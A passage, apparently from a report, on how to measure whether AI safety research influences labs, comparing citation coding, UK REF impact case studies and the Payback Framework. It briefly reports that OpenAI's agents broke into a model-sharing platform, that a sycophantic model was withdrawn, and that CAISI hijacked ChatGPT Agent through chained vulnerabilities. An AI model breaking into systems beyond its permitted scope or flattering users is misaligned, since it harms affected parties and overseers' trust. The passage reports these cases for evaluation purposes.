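The CAIS contribution would count as an outside test. Some influences, such as incidents, have no research source to code. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the evaluation was "informed by the Hugging Face incident", in which the company's agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models. Coders should record incidents like this separately, because otherwise they would tend to credit research with changes that came from a failure.

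Before reading the cards, the evaluators should also list outside tests and methods that a lab could have used, with the date when each became available. This supplies the denominator that Grant and colleagues lacked. Three measures follow:

Outside share = outside references ÷ all references

Outside use = outside references coded as test, method or rule ÷ all references

Uptake = listed works that the lab visibly used ÷ all listed works

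Suppose a card has 120 references, of which 50 are to outside work, and coders classify 10 of those 50 as tests, methods or rules. The evaluators had listed 80 candidate works, and 8 of the 10 are among them. The outside share is 42% (50 of 120), outside use is 8% (10 of 120) and uptake is 10% (8 of 80). Reporting only the outside share would make the lab look much more receptive than it does on the other two measures. The uptake figure is a minimum, because the lab may have used some of the other 72 works without mentioning them.

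Comparisons between labs would be risky. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that how often model cards use safety-related words depends more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical features. Cards from Meta and Google used such words more than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Citing habits probably vary in the same way, so it would be safer to compare each lab with its own earlier cards. Even then, a rise in outside references might only mean that the lab now cites more of everything. The coding and mathematics sections can serve as a rough control. If outside references rise in the safety sections but not in these, a general change in citing habits is a less likely explanation.

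A high score shouldn't become a goal for labs either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI evaluations, warns that developers may present complete documentation as if it were evidence of rigorous testing. If funders or journalists started ranking labs by outside references, a lab could quickly improve its rank by adding references to the background section. The measures of use and uptake are harder to inflate, because the lab would have to report a result, a method or a rule.

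At least two people should code a sample independently before anyone codes the rest. The judgement about a reference's role is likely to cause the most disagreement, as the judgement about announcements did in Zhu's study of frameworks. A language model, preferably one not made by a lab in the study, could do much of the first pass. Coders could then send each lab its own results and ask for corrections. Learning from a lab that a test coded as a "method" was "background", or that an uncited paper had prompted a new safeguard, would be more informative than coding another hundred references.

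## Impact case studies

An impact case study describes in detail how people used one body of research. Citation counts cover thousands of papers but give little of this detail. British universities submitted 13,766 case studies to the first two rounds of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in 2014 and 2021. REF results guide how funding bodies distribute about £2 billion a year, so universities have a financial incentive to make their case studies persuasive.

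### The template and the grades

The REF counts almost any effect outside academia as impact, including effects on the economy, public policy, health and culture. A case study in the first two rounds followed a fixed set of headings, and in 2014 it could run to four pages. For the earlier example of the language paper, the case study might look like this:

| Heading | What the team might write |
| --- | --- |
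| Summary of the impact | A lab now tests its safeguards in forty languages |
| Underpinning research | The team found that the safeguards failed in less common languages |
| References to the research | The paper, and up to five related ones |
| Details of the impact | Who at the lab used the findings, what changed, when, and who benefited |
| Sources to corroborate the impact | The lab's system card, and an employee who can confirm the story |

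*An analysis of the contributions of the Collaborations for Leadership* (Bangar, Mawson and Cooke, 2026) compares the first two rounds of the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF). The final rules for the third round came out in November 2026, and Dementia Researcher's *REF 2029 Guidance* (2026) summarises them.

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of impact in the overall score | 20% | 25% | 25% |
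| Period of the research | 1993–2013 | 2000–2020 | From 2008 |
| Period of the impact | 2008–2013 | 2013–2020 | August 2020–July 2028 |
| Case studies submitted | 6,975 | 6,791 | Due in November 2028 |
| Case studies in the public database | 6,679 | 6,361 | |
| Share with three or four stars | 84% | 88% | Results due in December 2029 |

The case studies' weight grew more than the first row shows. In 2014, four of the 20 percentage points came from a separate statement of each department's strategy, so the case studies counted for only 16%.

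Panels grade each case study from four stars (outstanding) down to unclassified. They consider its reach, which is how widely the effect spread among the people it could have affected, and its significance, which is how strongly it affected them. *Measuring the Impact of Research* (Chowdhury, Koya and Philipson, 2016) reports that three panel members had to agree on each grade in 2014. At least one of the three was a research user, such as someone from a company, charity or public body. Users made up 23% of all assessors, and the rest were academics.

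RAND Europe, a research institute that evaluated the 2014 round, estimated that universities spent £55 million presenting their impact. That is about £7,900 per case study.

The rules for 2029 are looser in some ways. A briefing by NCCPE (2026), a centre that advises universities on public engagement, notes that universities no longer have to show that the underpinning research was of at least two-star quality (internationally recognised), and that they can now explain shared and incremental contributions more fully. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) adds that they no longer have to flag a case study that continues one from an earlier round. Anyone counting impacts across rounds will therefore have to find the repeats themselves.

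### What the grades reflect

For *The Evaluation Scale* (2016), Derrick and Samuel interviewed 62 of the medicine and life sciences assessors shortly before the 2014 panels began grading. The assessors disagreed about how closely the quality of research and its impact were related; 29 thought they were related, and another 17 thought the relationship was weak. Some planned to give high grades to any well-evidenced impact, but 14 worried about rewarding harmful ones. Several mentioned the discredited research on the MMR vaccine, which had an enormous impact because it led parents not to vaccinate their children. Another 22 thought that achieving impact was not really a researcher's job.

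These were expectations, and the panels may have settled many of the disagreements once they started work. *Beyond Academia* (Terämä, Smallman and colleagues, 2016) reports that RAND Europe later found that a large majority of panellists considered the process fair, reliable and robust. But according to Chowdhury and colleagues, 34% of assessors thought the process unreliable for judging significance, and 30% thought it unreliable for judging reach.

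The 2029 definition of significance now addresses the MMR problem, at least in its wording. Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact* gives the definition as the extent to which outcomes "have improved" for the people affected. Evaluators of AI labs should still judge influence and benefit separately, because a change in practice may not be an improvement.

The grading procedure may partly explain the high share of top grades. Some assessors in medicine and the life sciences used a scale of up to eight points in their discussions, then converted everything from four to eight into four stars. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that some of those case studies would have scored lower on an ordinary four-point scale. A method that puts 88% of cases in the top two grades does little to help a funder choose between them.

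One way to check the grades is to compare them with other measures. Ravenscroft, Liakata and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring scientific impact beyond academia*, extracted 6,627 references from the 2014 REF case studies. They found 1,052 of the papers, from 647 case studies, in open databases covering computer science, physics, mathematics and medicine. The REF publishes only the spread of grades for each department, so they averaged their measures by department, which gave 235 groups to compare.

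| Measure | Correlation with impact grade |
| --- | --- |
| Citations, adjusted for field and year | 0.035 |
| Authors' average h-index | −0.005 |
| Attention online (Altmetric score) | −0.080 |
| h-index of the case study's own papers | 0.141 |

A set of papers has an h-index of three if three of them have at least three citations each. All four correlations are weak, and a model that combined several such measures predicted the grades less accurately than guessing the average every time.

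Ravenscroft and colleagues conclude that impact grades and citations measure different things. They are probably right, but their data would have pushed the correlations towards zero even if the two were related. Most case studies received three or four stars, so the grades varied little. A department's grade covered all its case studies, while the citation figures covered only those with a matching paper. About 40% of the papers had no Altmetric score. In computer science, the field closest to AI, the correlation for the last measure in the table was 0.42, but this is one of twenty correlations for separate fields, so it may be partly due to chance.

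Even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the case studies were accurate, because citations are a poor record of influence too.

In *Exploring the application of machine learning to expert evaluation of research impact* (2023), Williams, Michalska and colleagues asked what distinguishes high-scoring case studies from low-scoring ones. They gave every 2014 case study its department's average grade, then labelled the top 20% in each broad field "high" and the bottom 20% "low". They trained five models to tell the two groups apart, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

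| What the models had to go on | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Institution | 83.1% |
| Wording | 75.5% |
| Citations and other publication data | 60.6% |
| Discipline | 58.5% |
| Readability and tone | 57.5% |
| Citations in policy documents | 56.8% |

The first row does not prove that panels reward prestige. All the case studies from a department shared one label, and the researchers divided the case studies at random between training and testing. A model that could identify the department could therefore often predict the label from other case studies it was trained on. One model given both the institution and the discipline was right 99.3% of the time. The text can also identify the institution, since many case studies name their university or city. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are only estimates.

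Some favouritism is still possible. Terämä and colleagues found that departments with higher research grades also tended to have higher impact grades. Good research may lead to more impact, richer universities may do better at both, or panels that admired the research may have graded its impact generously. It isn't possible to tell these explanations apart from the published grades.

### How true stories can mislead

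A university chooses which case studies to submit, and it chooses successes. In 2014, a department with 30 researchers needed only four. This selection hides failures and makes coincidences look like evidence. For example, a safety organisation might finish 40 projects, two of which changed a lab's practice. If each of the other 38 had a 10% chance of being followed by a matching change that a lab made for its own reasons, there would be about four coincidences. The organisation could then write up about six success stories, and about two-thirds of them would be wrong about the cause, even if every date and quotation was accurate.

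The REF is meant partly to find and reward outstanding examples, not to measure a success rate, and it requires larger departments to submit more than their single best one. Those are reasonable choices for the REF, but they don't help a funder who wants to know how often safety research works.

Researchers also judge their own impact in these case studies. The REF guards against this with corroborating sources and with research users on its panels. Both are worth copying, though assessors in 2014 complained that they had limited access to the corroborating evidence. The sources are also not always independent. *Research impact in the community-based health sciences* (Greenhalgh and Fahy, 2015) found that researchers who claimed to have influenced a clinical guideline often sat on the group that wrote it. Similarly, a safety researcher who moves to a lab and then confirms that her old team's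 paper was influential would not be an independent source.

Whoever writes an impact case study decides which contributors it names. Bangar and colleagues searched the 2014 database for case studies involving a group of English health research partnerships. They found three more case studies only by asking the partnerships directly and checking other reports. In AI safety, several groups often work on the same problem, so each could claim the same change without mentioning the others. A funder who added up the claims would count that one change several times.

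Greenhalgh and Fahy provide the best evidence on what kind of story the format encourages. Greenhalgh read all 162 case studies that universities had submitted to the 2014 panel on public health, health services research and primary care. Fahy independently coded a random fifth of them, and the two agreed 89% of the time. In 161 of the 162, the authors presented the impact mainly as a direct result of the research. The most common claims were about documents and decisions, and far fewer were about patients:

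| Claimed effect | Case studies (of 162) |
| --- | --- |
| Influenced a clinical guideline | 122 |
| Influenced policy | 88 |
| Changed clinical or public health practice | 84 |
| Reduced illness or its severity | 44 |
| Reduced deaths | 25 |
| Improved quality of life | 5 |

Few of the case studies documented whether doctors were following the guideline. Research on how evidence influences policy finds that direct effects are uncommon, so it is suspicious that 161 of the 162 case studies reported them. Greenhalgh and Fahy think the template is partly responsible, because authors had to describe the research first and the impact second. The one case study in which researchers and local organisations had mainly produced the knowledge together didn't fit that order, and its submission scored poorly.

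They also consider the opposite explanation, that impact in this field really is mostly direct, and can't rule it out because universities may have held back their messier cases. The senior panel for medicine strongly defended the case study format and warned against replacing it with automated metrics. Terämä and colleagues analysed the language of 6,637 case studies from all fields and found no type of impact that panels rewarded more than the others. That is some reassurance about the grading, but it doesn't show which cases universities chose not to submit.

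In AI safety, this bias would favour testers who find a flaw that a lab then fixes over research that gradually changes how a lab's staff think. In the earlier example, papers led a lab to disguise its tests, but no single paper caused that change and nobody could say when it happened.

Skilled writing probably also improves grades, but only modestly. Some universities hired specialist writers or consultants in 2014. Chowdhury and colleagues compared 363 case studies from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments in five fields, and found that grades were linked to, among other things, how authors presented their grants, patents and similar achievements. Williams and colleagues found that high-scoring case studies were easier to read on average, although readability and tone alone predicted scores only slightly better than guessing. At least one panel thought professional polish could backfire,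 and complained that a lack of academic language had made some case studies harder to judge.

For our purposes, the most serious weakness of impact case studies is that universities don't have to estimate what would have happened without the research. For example, the title of the University of Bristol's case study on cot death credited its research with a worldwide fall in deaths. Greenhalgh and Fahy treat the case study as a model of good practice, and the research may well have saved many lives. But the template didn't require Bristol to consider how many of those lives another team would have saved by publishing the same finding a year later.

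Some of the assessors whom Derrick and Samuel interviewed planned to examine causation closely, by asking how reliably the evidence tied the impact to the research. This tests whether the research contributed to the impact, but not whether the impact would have happened without it.

### Grading two claims about AI safety work

Safety organisations also publish claims about their influence. As mentioned earlier, NIST claims that CAISI's research improved OpenAI's security, and UK AISI claims that other organisations have adopted its Inspect toolkit. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI could enter the REF, which is for British universities, but the template fits both claims well enough to try.

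| | CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI's Inspect toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underpinning research | An attack that combined two vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking AI agents | Software for running evaluations |
| Impact | OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day | Apollo Research gave up its own system, and METR built its platform on Inspect |
| Reach | One product, but potentially many of its users | Two named evaluators |
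| Significance | High, because an intruder could have controlled the computer the agent was using | Moderate, because evaluators mostly exchanged one tool for another |
| Does a lab corroborate it? | Yes, in OpenAI's own post | No |
| Plausible grade | Three stars | Two or three stars |

The grades are close, although only one of the claims is about a lab. The REF counts evaluators as beneficiaries, so a panel would have no reason to mark Inspect down. The row on corroboration is more useful than the grade for judging whether safety research changes what labs do.

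OpenAI's confirmation is fairly strong evidence that the fix happened and that CAISI's testers prompted it. The company described a specific flaw in its own product, which is more embarrassing than thanking outsiders in general terms. NIST's statement adds little further evidence.

The CAISI claim would also have been a poor fit for earlier rounds of the REF. The testers reported their findings privately to OpenAI, so they would have had little to list under "references to the research", and a panel would have struggled to judge whether the work met the two-star threshold. That threshold could have excluded some of the research that labs act on fastest.

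The Inspect claim has stronger evidence for its counterfactual than the ChatGPT Agent claim. Apollo already had a working system, so it is reasonably clear what it would have used without Inspect. It would still have tested models, perhaps more slowly or at greater cost. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent would have stayed open without CAISI. A REF panel could award three stars without knowing whether OpenAI's own staff were about to find them, in which case the tests saved a few days of exposure, or an attacker would have found them first, in which case the tests could have prevented serious harm.

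### What a template for AI labs should add

To capture failures as well as successes, an organisation should register each project when it starts, along with the lab practice it hopes to change and a date for checking. On that date, someone outside the organisation should randomly choose which projects to write up. A small sample would give only a rough estimate of how many projects succeeded. If ten of 40 projects were written up and one had succeeded, the true number of successes among the 40 could plausibly be anywhere from one to 16. Ten full case studies would also cost about £79,000 at the REF's average. A cheaper option is to record in a line or two whether each of the 40 projects was followed by the change it aimed for, and to write full case studies for only a random few.

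**Rival explanations.** A case study should list everything else that could have caused the change, such as an incident, a new law, a competitor's product or the lab's own research, and give the evidence found for each. For example, a team that had published on sycophancy before April 2025 could have written a factually correct case study saying that its paper came out and OpenAI later committed to testing for the problem. A section on rival explanations would have forced the team to mention that OpenAI had just withdrawn a sycophantic model, which is a much more obvious reason for the new tests. Process-tracing tests could then help to choose between the explanations.

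**A lab witness.** The best witness is someone who took part in the decision and has no tie to the research team. They should answer questions before reading the team's account, so that it doesn't shape their memory:

- When did you first hear about this research?
- What was the lab already planning to do?
- Who had to approve the change, and what persuaded them?
- What would have made you do it later, or not at all?

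The last question invites speculation. The second is more valuable, because plans leave records that the witness can check.

Labs may refuse to let staff answer in public. The REF offers a partial solution by letting universities submit confidential case studies, which stay out of the public database. Universities submitted several hundred of these in the first two rounds. A trusted assessor could similarly read a lab's statement in private and publish only a judgement of how well it supported the claim. If a lab won't take part, the assessor should mark the claim as uncorroborated rather than false. Even with these measures, case studies would probably depend on the same few labs that answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaires.

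The assessor should also give separate grades for the size of the change and the strength of the evidence that research caused it. The REF's single grade makes it hard to distinguish a large change with a doubtful cause from a small one with a clear cause. CAISI's claim would get a high grade for evidence that its tests prompted the fix, but any grade for the size of the change would need a wide range.

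Funders should be careful about tying money to these grades. Greenhalgh and Fahy feared that the REF would push researchers towards "safe" impacts and away from slower work with the public and policymakers. They proposed giving credit for activities that could lead to impact, such as building relationships with policymakers. In AI safety, that could protect researchers whose ideas take years to spread, but it would also let an organisation score well for meeting lab staff even if the lab changed nothing. It would be better to record such activities without grading them, and to reassess slow projects after a few years.

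## The Payback Framework: following research forward

An evaluator who uses the Payback Framework starts with a grant and finds out what, if anything, came of it, whereas the author of an impact case study starts with a success. Buxton and Hanney devised the framework in 1996 to evaluate research on health services. Despite its name, it doesn't put a money value on research. It was the most widely used approach in the review by Greenhalgh and colleagues, where 27 of the 110 studies applied it. In *Evaluating cancer research impact*, Hanna, Boyd and Jones (2021) later examined 40 reviews of impact methods, which described the Payback Framework more often than any other framework.

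### Seven stages and five categories

Half of the framework is a model of how research leads to benefits. It has seven stages, numbered 0 to 6, and two "interfaces" where researchers deal with the people who might use their work. One of the grants traced in *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* (Wooding, Hanney and colleagues, 2014) illustrates each step. It paid for an evaluation of Heartstart Scotland, a campaign that put automated defibrillators in all of Scotland's ambulances.

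| Step | What happens | Heartstart Scotland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 0: topic | Someone identifies a question | Do defibrillators in ambulances save lives? |
| Interface A: selection | Funders and users help to shape the project | Senior ambulance staff took part, and the lead researcher chaired the campaign's evaluation committee |
| Stage 1: inputs | The team gets money, staff and access | A heart charity and the government paid |
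| Stage 2: research | The team does the work | Crews supplied data on every attempt at defibrillation |
| Stage 3: primary outputs | The team produces papers, data and trained people | Papers and a large database |
| Interface B: dissemination | Potential users hear about the results | Talks, papers and regular contact with crews |
| Stage 4: secondary outputs | Others write policies or develop products | Resuscitation guidelines used the papers from 1992 onwards |
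| Stage 5: adoption | Practitioners or the public change what they do | The results almost certainly helped persuade other ambulance services to buy defibrillators |
| Stage 6: final outcomes | Health or the economy improves | More people survived cardiac arrests outside hospital |

Research rarely moves through these steps in order, so the model also has feedback loops. In Scotland, managers used early results to improve the campaign while the research was still under way. Wooding and colleagues give most of the credit for the lives saved to the campaign, not to its evaluation.

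The other half of the framework is a list of five categories of benefit:

- knowledge, such as papers
- future research, such as trained staff and better-chosen questions
- policies and products
- health and health services, including lower costs and fairer access
- the wider economy, such as exports or fewer working days lost to illness.

### From a list of grants to a set of scores

The Heartstart grant was part of Project Retrosight, an unusually careful application of the framework led by RAND Europe and Brunel University. The team worked in six steps:

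1. They listed 1,347 grants for research on heart disease and stroke that funders in Australia, Canada and the UK had awarded between 1989 and 1993.
2. They sent the lead researchers, or investigators, a short web survey and used the answers to sort the grants into high and low payback.
3. They chose grants at random from those whose investigators had replied, balancing the sample by country, type of research, size and estimated payback.
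4. They interviewed each investigator in person, along with some colleagues, competitors and users of the work. They also read grant documents where they could and analysed citations.
5. They asked the investigator to check each case study, and at least one outside expert to review it.
6. They gave the results to a panel of nine, who rated every grant from 0 to 9 in each category. The panel then met for two days to discuss the largest disagreements and rated the grants again.

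This produced 29 case studies.

| Category | Grants with some benefit (of 29) | Mean rating, basic research | Mean rating, clinical research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 29 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Future research | 29 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Policies and products | 23 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Health | 19 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Wider economy | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A rating of 9 meant the most payback in this set of grants, so the ratings mean little outside it. Within the set, ratings for knowledge correlated only weakly with those for policies and products (0.13) and health (0.12). Wooding and colleagues conclude that funders shouldn't treat academic success as a proxy for wider benefits. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With 29 grants, the first correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.47. Basic research also scored higher on knowledge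 and lower on policy than clinical research did, so pooling the two could hide a positive correlation within each.

### How often grants have wider effects

*The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes* (Hanney, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) collected studies that had assessed every project in a programme. Sixteen of those studies drew on the Payback Framework. In the median programme, 35% of projects had influenced policy, or their investigators said they had. The medians were 32% for clinical practice and 27% for health or health services. The policy figure ranged from 5% to 100%, partly because some evaluators assessed projects too early and some programmes funded basic research.

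Much of the variation came from who had wanted the research. Across nine programmes of health technology assessment, which advises health services on whether treatments are worth paying for, the median share of projects that influenced policy was 77%. In the British programme, 96% of the reviews commissioned for the body that issues national guidance influenced policy, compared with 60% of other projects. Tests that a government institute runs under an agreement with a lab resemble the commissioned reviews, because someone is already waiting for the answer. A high rate of uptake is less impressive in such cases, since the decision-maker was going to make a decision anyway.

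A study from Thailand shows how a score can overstate influence. *Supporting evidence-informed policy* (Thathong, Udomaksorn and colleagues, 2026) scored all 68 economic evaluations of medicines that a national committee had requested and then ruled on between 2010 and 2018. An evaluation got 4, the top score for informing policy, if the decision agreed with its result and came within three years, and 3 if the decision agreed but took four to six years. By this standard, 61 of the 68 scored well. But the committee might have made some of the same decisions without the evaluations. The standard for agreement must also have been fairly loose, because 19 of the 68 decisions went against what the cost-effectiveness threshold alone would have implied.

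The Thai scoring rules' use of checkable facts, such as the date of a decision or the journal that published a report, is still worth copying. The Retrosight panel's ratings required much more judgement. But Thathong and colleagues didn't test whether independent scorers would reach the same results, so the rules may be less clear than they appear.

### Checking what investigators report

Most Payback studies rely mainly on evidence from the people who received the funding. In *A narrative review of research impact assessment models and methods*, Milat, Bauman and Redman (2015) found only four studies that had interviewed users of research outside academia. They warn that relying on investigators leaves the process open to "gilding the lily" about their own impact.

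The best check on an investigator's survey answers is a full case study of the same grant. *Conducting retrospective impact analysis to inform a medical research charity's funding strategies* (Hanney, Watt and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison for Asthma UK. The researchers surveyed ten research fellows and the leaders of 153 projects, and 59% replied. Project leaders claimed an influence on policy for only 13% of the projects. The researchers then wrote case studies of nine projects and two fellowships, and searched clinical guidelines for the influence that project leaders had claimed. They generally found no exaggeration, and often found guideline citations that the investigators hadn't mentioned.

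Hanney and colleagues' review of 36 programmes describes a similar comparison in the North Thames region of England. Evaluators there scored 115 questionnaires, wrote case studies of 19 projects and scored those projects again. The second score often differed from the first, but the questionnaires didn't systematically understate the benefits, and investigators generally hadn't greatly exaggerated them. A survey may therefore be reasonably accurate about a whole portfolio while being wrong about many individual grants.

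These studies are less reassuring for AI safety research for two reasons. The Asthma UK team picked projects that looked likely to be successes, so they learned little about doubtful claims from weaker projects. They also had public guidelines to check, whereas there is usually no way to check a claim that a lab changed its training data.

Incentives may differ too. Hanney and colleagues limit their conclusion about Asthma UK to studies in which the answers have no clear link to future funding. A safety non-profit that depends on one large donor would struggle to believe that its answers had no such link. One remedy is not to show the funder the raw answers. For *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects* (2009), Kalucy, Jackson-Bowers and colleagues withheld recordings and transcripts from their own advisory committee because its members might later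 help allocate grants.

Investigators also make honest mistakes. Kalucy and colleagues traced four Australian projects and found that investigators knew a fair amount about their papers, their staff and local policy, but little about effects on patients or the economy. The leaders of one project had moved away and changed research subjects, and they knew less than those who had stayed in touch with users. Many safety researchers change jobs within a couple of years, so they may lose track of their work's effects just as quickly.

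### Why failures belong in the sample

Retrosight shows what evaluators can miss if they study only successes. All five of the clinical grants with the highest wider impact had investigators who worked with practitioners or patients to plan the research or promote its use, but so did two of the four with the lowest. Someone who looked only at the top five might conclude that this contact explained their impact. If contact made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in six. Retrosight's researchers had also drawn up their list of possible factors partly by reading the high- and low-impact cases, which makes a chance pattern easier to find.

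Contact with potential users may well help research affect what they do. *A systematic evaluation of payback of publicly funded health and health services research in Hong Kong* (Kwan, Johnston and colleagues, 2007) surveyed the leaders of 205 projects and found that those who had liaised with potential users were more likely to report effects on policy and practice. But the same people reported both the contact and the effects, and users may seek out researchers whose findings already look useful. Before a safety funder requires its grantees to meet lab staff, it should find out how many of the grantees whose research didn't change what labs do had also met them.

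To estimate a success rate, a sample must also include failures in the right proportion. Retrosight deliberately included about as many low-payback grants as high-payback ones, so we can't use its result, that 23 of 29 influenced policies or products, as the rate for all 1,347. Suppose 20% of a funder's grants are high-payback, and that 90% of the high-payback grants and 60% of the low-payback ones influenced policy. A sample with equal numbers of each would give 75%, but the true rate would be (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 60%) = 66%.

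Large benefits are rare, which makes small samples risky. *Project Retrosight* (Pollitt, Wooding and colleagues, 2011) reports that a minority of the projects produced most of the economic impact. An American study in the 36-programme review found that only six of 28 clinical trials had led to better health, yet the estimated return on the whole programme was 46% a year. If one safety grant in 20 has a large effect, a random sample of 20 from a big portfolio has a 36% chance of missing them all. This is another reason to check every grant briefly and use random sampling only for the full case studies.

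A complete list of grants doesn't guarantee complete data. Six of the first 28 investigators the Retrosight team selected declined to take part. People whose projects failed may be especially reluctant, so evaluators should report missing replies as unknown rather than leave them out of the total.

### Objections to the framework

**The framework takes too much work.** Kalucy and colleagues conducted 13 interviews for their four projects. Arranging them took 39 repeat emails and 19 phone calls, and coding the transcripts and compiling the case studies took about 15 days. At that rate, coding and compiling for 20 grants would take about 75 days. Searles, Doran and colleagues (2016), in *An approach to measuring and encouraging research translation and research impact*, warn that funders may not measure impact at all if it becomes a disproportionate burden. Their version of the framework collects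 data while the research is under way. This should also improve the data, since only one of Kalucy and colleagues' four investigators could supply a list of conference presentations. A safety team could keep a dated log of its contacts with labs with very little effort.

**The model is still largely linear, even with its feedback loops.** In Kalucy and colleagues' study, a randomised trial fitted the stages well, but a project in which health workers helped with the research and used early findings did not. Projects in which outside testers work with a lab's engineers before a launch would fit poorly too. Wooding and colleagues also identified at least five routes by which the Heartstart evaluation had an effect. Evaluators can still use the stages as a list of places to look for evidence, as long as they don't mark a project down for skipping some.

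**It has no category for relationships.** Kalucy and colleagues found that the projects had strengthened ties between researchers and their communities, which could help later work. Evaluators could add a category but, as with impact case studies, it seems better to record contacts without scoring them. Skills are less of a problem because they already belong under future research.

A single grant is the wrong unit to evaluate, because investigators often couldn't separate the effects of one project from those of their wider programme. This will be a serious problem for safety organisations that rely on general grants from several donors. Evaluators could instead trace a line of work and list everyone who paid for it, although they would then have to decide how to divide the credit.

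**Some research shouldn't change what people do.** One of the four Australian projects tested an intervention that didn't work, and another looked for poor care and didn't find it, so neither gave practitioners much reason to change. Similarly, a safety grant can fund research showing that a promising safeguard fails, and a lab is then right not to adopt it.

**It has no counterfactual**, so a grant can score well for a change that would have happened without it. Evaluators have tried to discount for this. Projects in the Asthma UK survey had cost £9.2 million and led to follow-on projects with almost £25 million from other funders. Hanney and colleagues asked investigators whether the original grant's contribution to each follow-on project was considerable, moderate or small, and multiplied the money by 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. That cut the total to £12.9 million, or £1.40 for every pound the charity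 had spent. The discount is better than claiming all £25 million, but the weights are guesses, and they measure shares of credit rather than what would have happened without the grant.

This last objection is the most serious because no adjustment to the stages would resolve it. Evaluators need other evidence to estimate how much difference a grant made.

### Rewriting the stages for a safety grant

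Suppose the team in the earlier example had received a grant to study whether safeguards fail in less common languages. An evaluator could trace it like this:

| Step | What happens | Evidence | What an outsider can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 0: topic | The team notices the failures | Notes and earlier papers | Everything except what the lab already knew |
| Interface A: selection | The team asks lab staff which languages matter, and a funder approves the project | The application and emails | Most of it |
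| Stage 1: inputs | The team gets money and access to models | The budget and access agreement | Most of it |
| Stage 2: research | The team builds and runs a test | Code and logs | All of it |
| Stage 3: primary outputs | The team publishes the test and trains a student | The paper, code and job records | All of it |
| Interface B: dissemination | The team briefs the lab | Dated emails and meeting notes | Only the team's side |
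| Stage 4: secondary outputs | The lab adds the test to its plans or framework | Internal plans and the framework | Only the framework |
| Stage 5: adoption | The lab runs the test and improves its safeguards | Internal results and the system card | Only what the lab reports, plus changes in how the product responds |
| Stage 6: final outcomes | Fewer people get dangerous help | Incident records and repeated tests | Some of it |

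Secrecy is greatest at stages 4 and 5, which matter most here. A new line in a safety framework is a stage 4 result because it is only a commitment. A change in practice is a stage 5 result.

The five categories need more rewriting than the stages, because research on AI safety can do harm. The Retrosight scale began at 0, as did the Thai one, so neither could record a project that made things worse. The Thai study's economic calculation could. It valued each medicine's health gains at the national threshold and subtracted the extra cost, and 12 of the 21 approved medicines came out negative. (The committee had recorded other reasons for approving them, such as the lack of any alternative treatment.)

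| Category | For a safety grant | Evidence | Negative payback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Findings, tests and tools that others can use | Papers, code and replications | A wrong result that misleads other researchers |
| Future research | Trained people and follow-on projects | Job records and later grants | Good researchers drawn into a dead end |
| Lab decisions | Changes in a lab's commitments or practice | Frameworks, system cards and lab staff | None, because this category measures only the size of a change |
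| Safety | Less harm from models | Tests repeated before and after, and incident records | Help for attackers, or false reassurance |
| Wider effects | Cheaper safeguards and fewer costly failures | Company and user data | Legitimate requests refused, or dangerous abilities developed sooner |

Keeping the third category neutral separates influence from benefit. A paper that leads a lab to drop a useful test would count as a large effect in that category and as a harm in the safety category.

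### Scoring a portfolio of twenty grants

Imagine a funder that reviews all 20 of its safety grants two years after they end. It surveys every investigator, checks public documents for every grant and commissions case studies of six chosen at random. Evaluators score the size of each effect from 0 to 3, using definitions that they wrote beforehand. For lab decisions, these might be:

| Score | Requirement |
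| --- | --- |
| 0 | Lab staff confirm that they didn't use the work, or any change would be public and there isn't one |
| 1 | The work contributed to a new commitment, or a lab tried it and stopped |
| 2 | The work contributed to a practice change at one lab |
| 3 | The work contributed to a practice change that altered a launch or spread to several labs |
| Hidden | The evidence is inside a lab that won't share it |
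| Not applicable | The research gave labs nothing to adopt |

A matching change isn't enough for a score of 2. The evaluators also need evidence that the lab knew about the work and used it, which would have excluded some of the agreement that the Thai study counted. The invented results are:

| | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Hidden | Not applicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
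| Future research | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Lab decisions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Safety benefits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Wider benefits | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Harms (negative) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

The language grant scored 3 for lab decisions because a lab delayed a launch to fix failures the test had revealed. It scored 2 for safety benefits because outsiders sent the same requests before and after the fix and got far fewer dangerous replies.

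Harms have their own row so that benefits can't conceal them. The larger harm came from a published collection of jailbreaks. A big lab used it to fix its safeguards, but attackers used it against a smaller company that hadn't fixed its own. That grant scored 2 for knowledge, 1 for future research, 2 for lab decisions, 1 for safety benefits and −2 for harm. Adding these up would give a positive total of 4, even if the attacks did far more damage than the fixes prevented. The smaller harm came from a quick new test that led a lab to drop a slower one, which had caught failures that the new test misses. Harms are probably under-recorded, since investigators have little reason to report them and attackers don't disclose which research they used.

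By the usual academic standards the portfolio did well, with 17 of the 20 grants scoring at least 1 for knowledge. Its effect on labs is much less certain. Three grants gave labs nothing to adopt. Of the other 17, five had a confirmed effect, three had no effect and nine are hidden. The success rate is 63% (5 of 8) if we ignore the hidden grants, 29% (5 of 17) if we count them as failures, and 82% (14 of 17) if we count them as successes.

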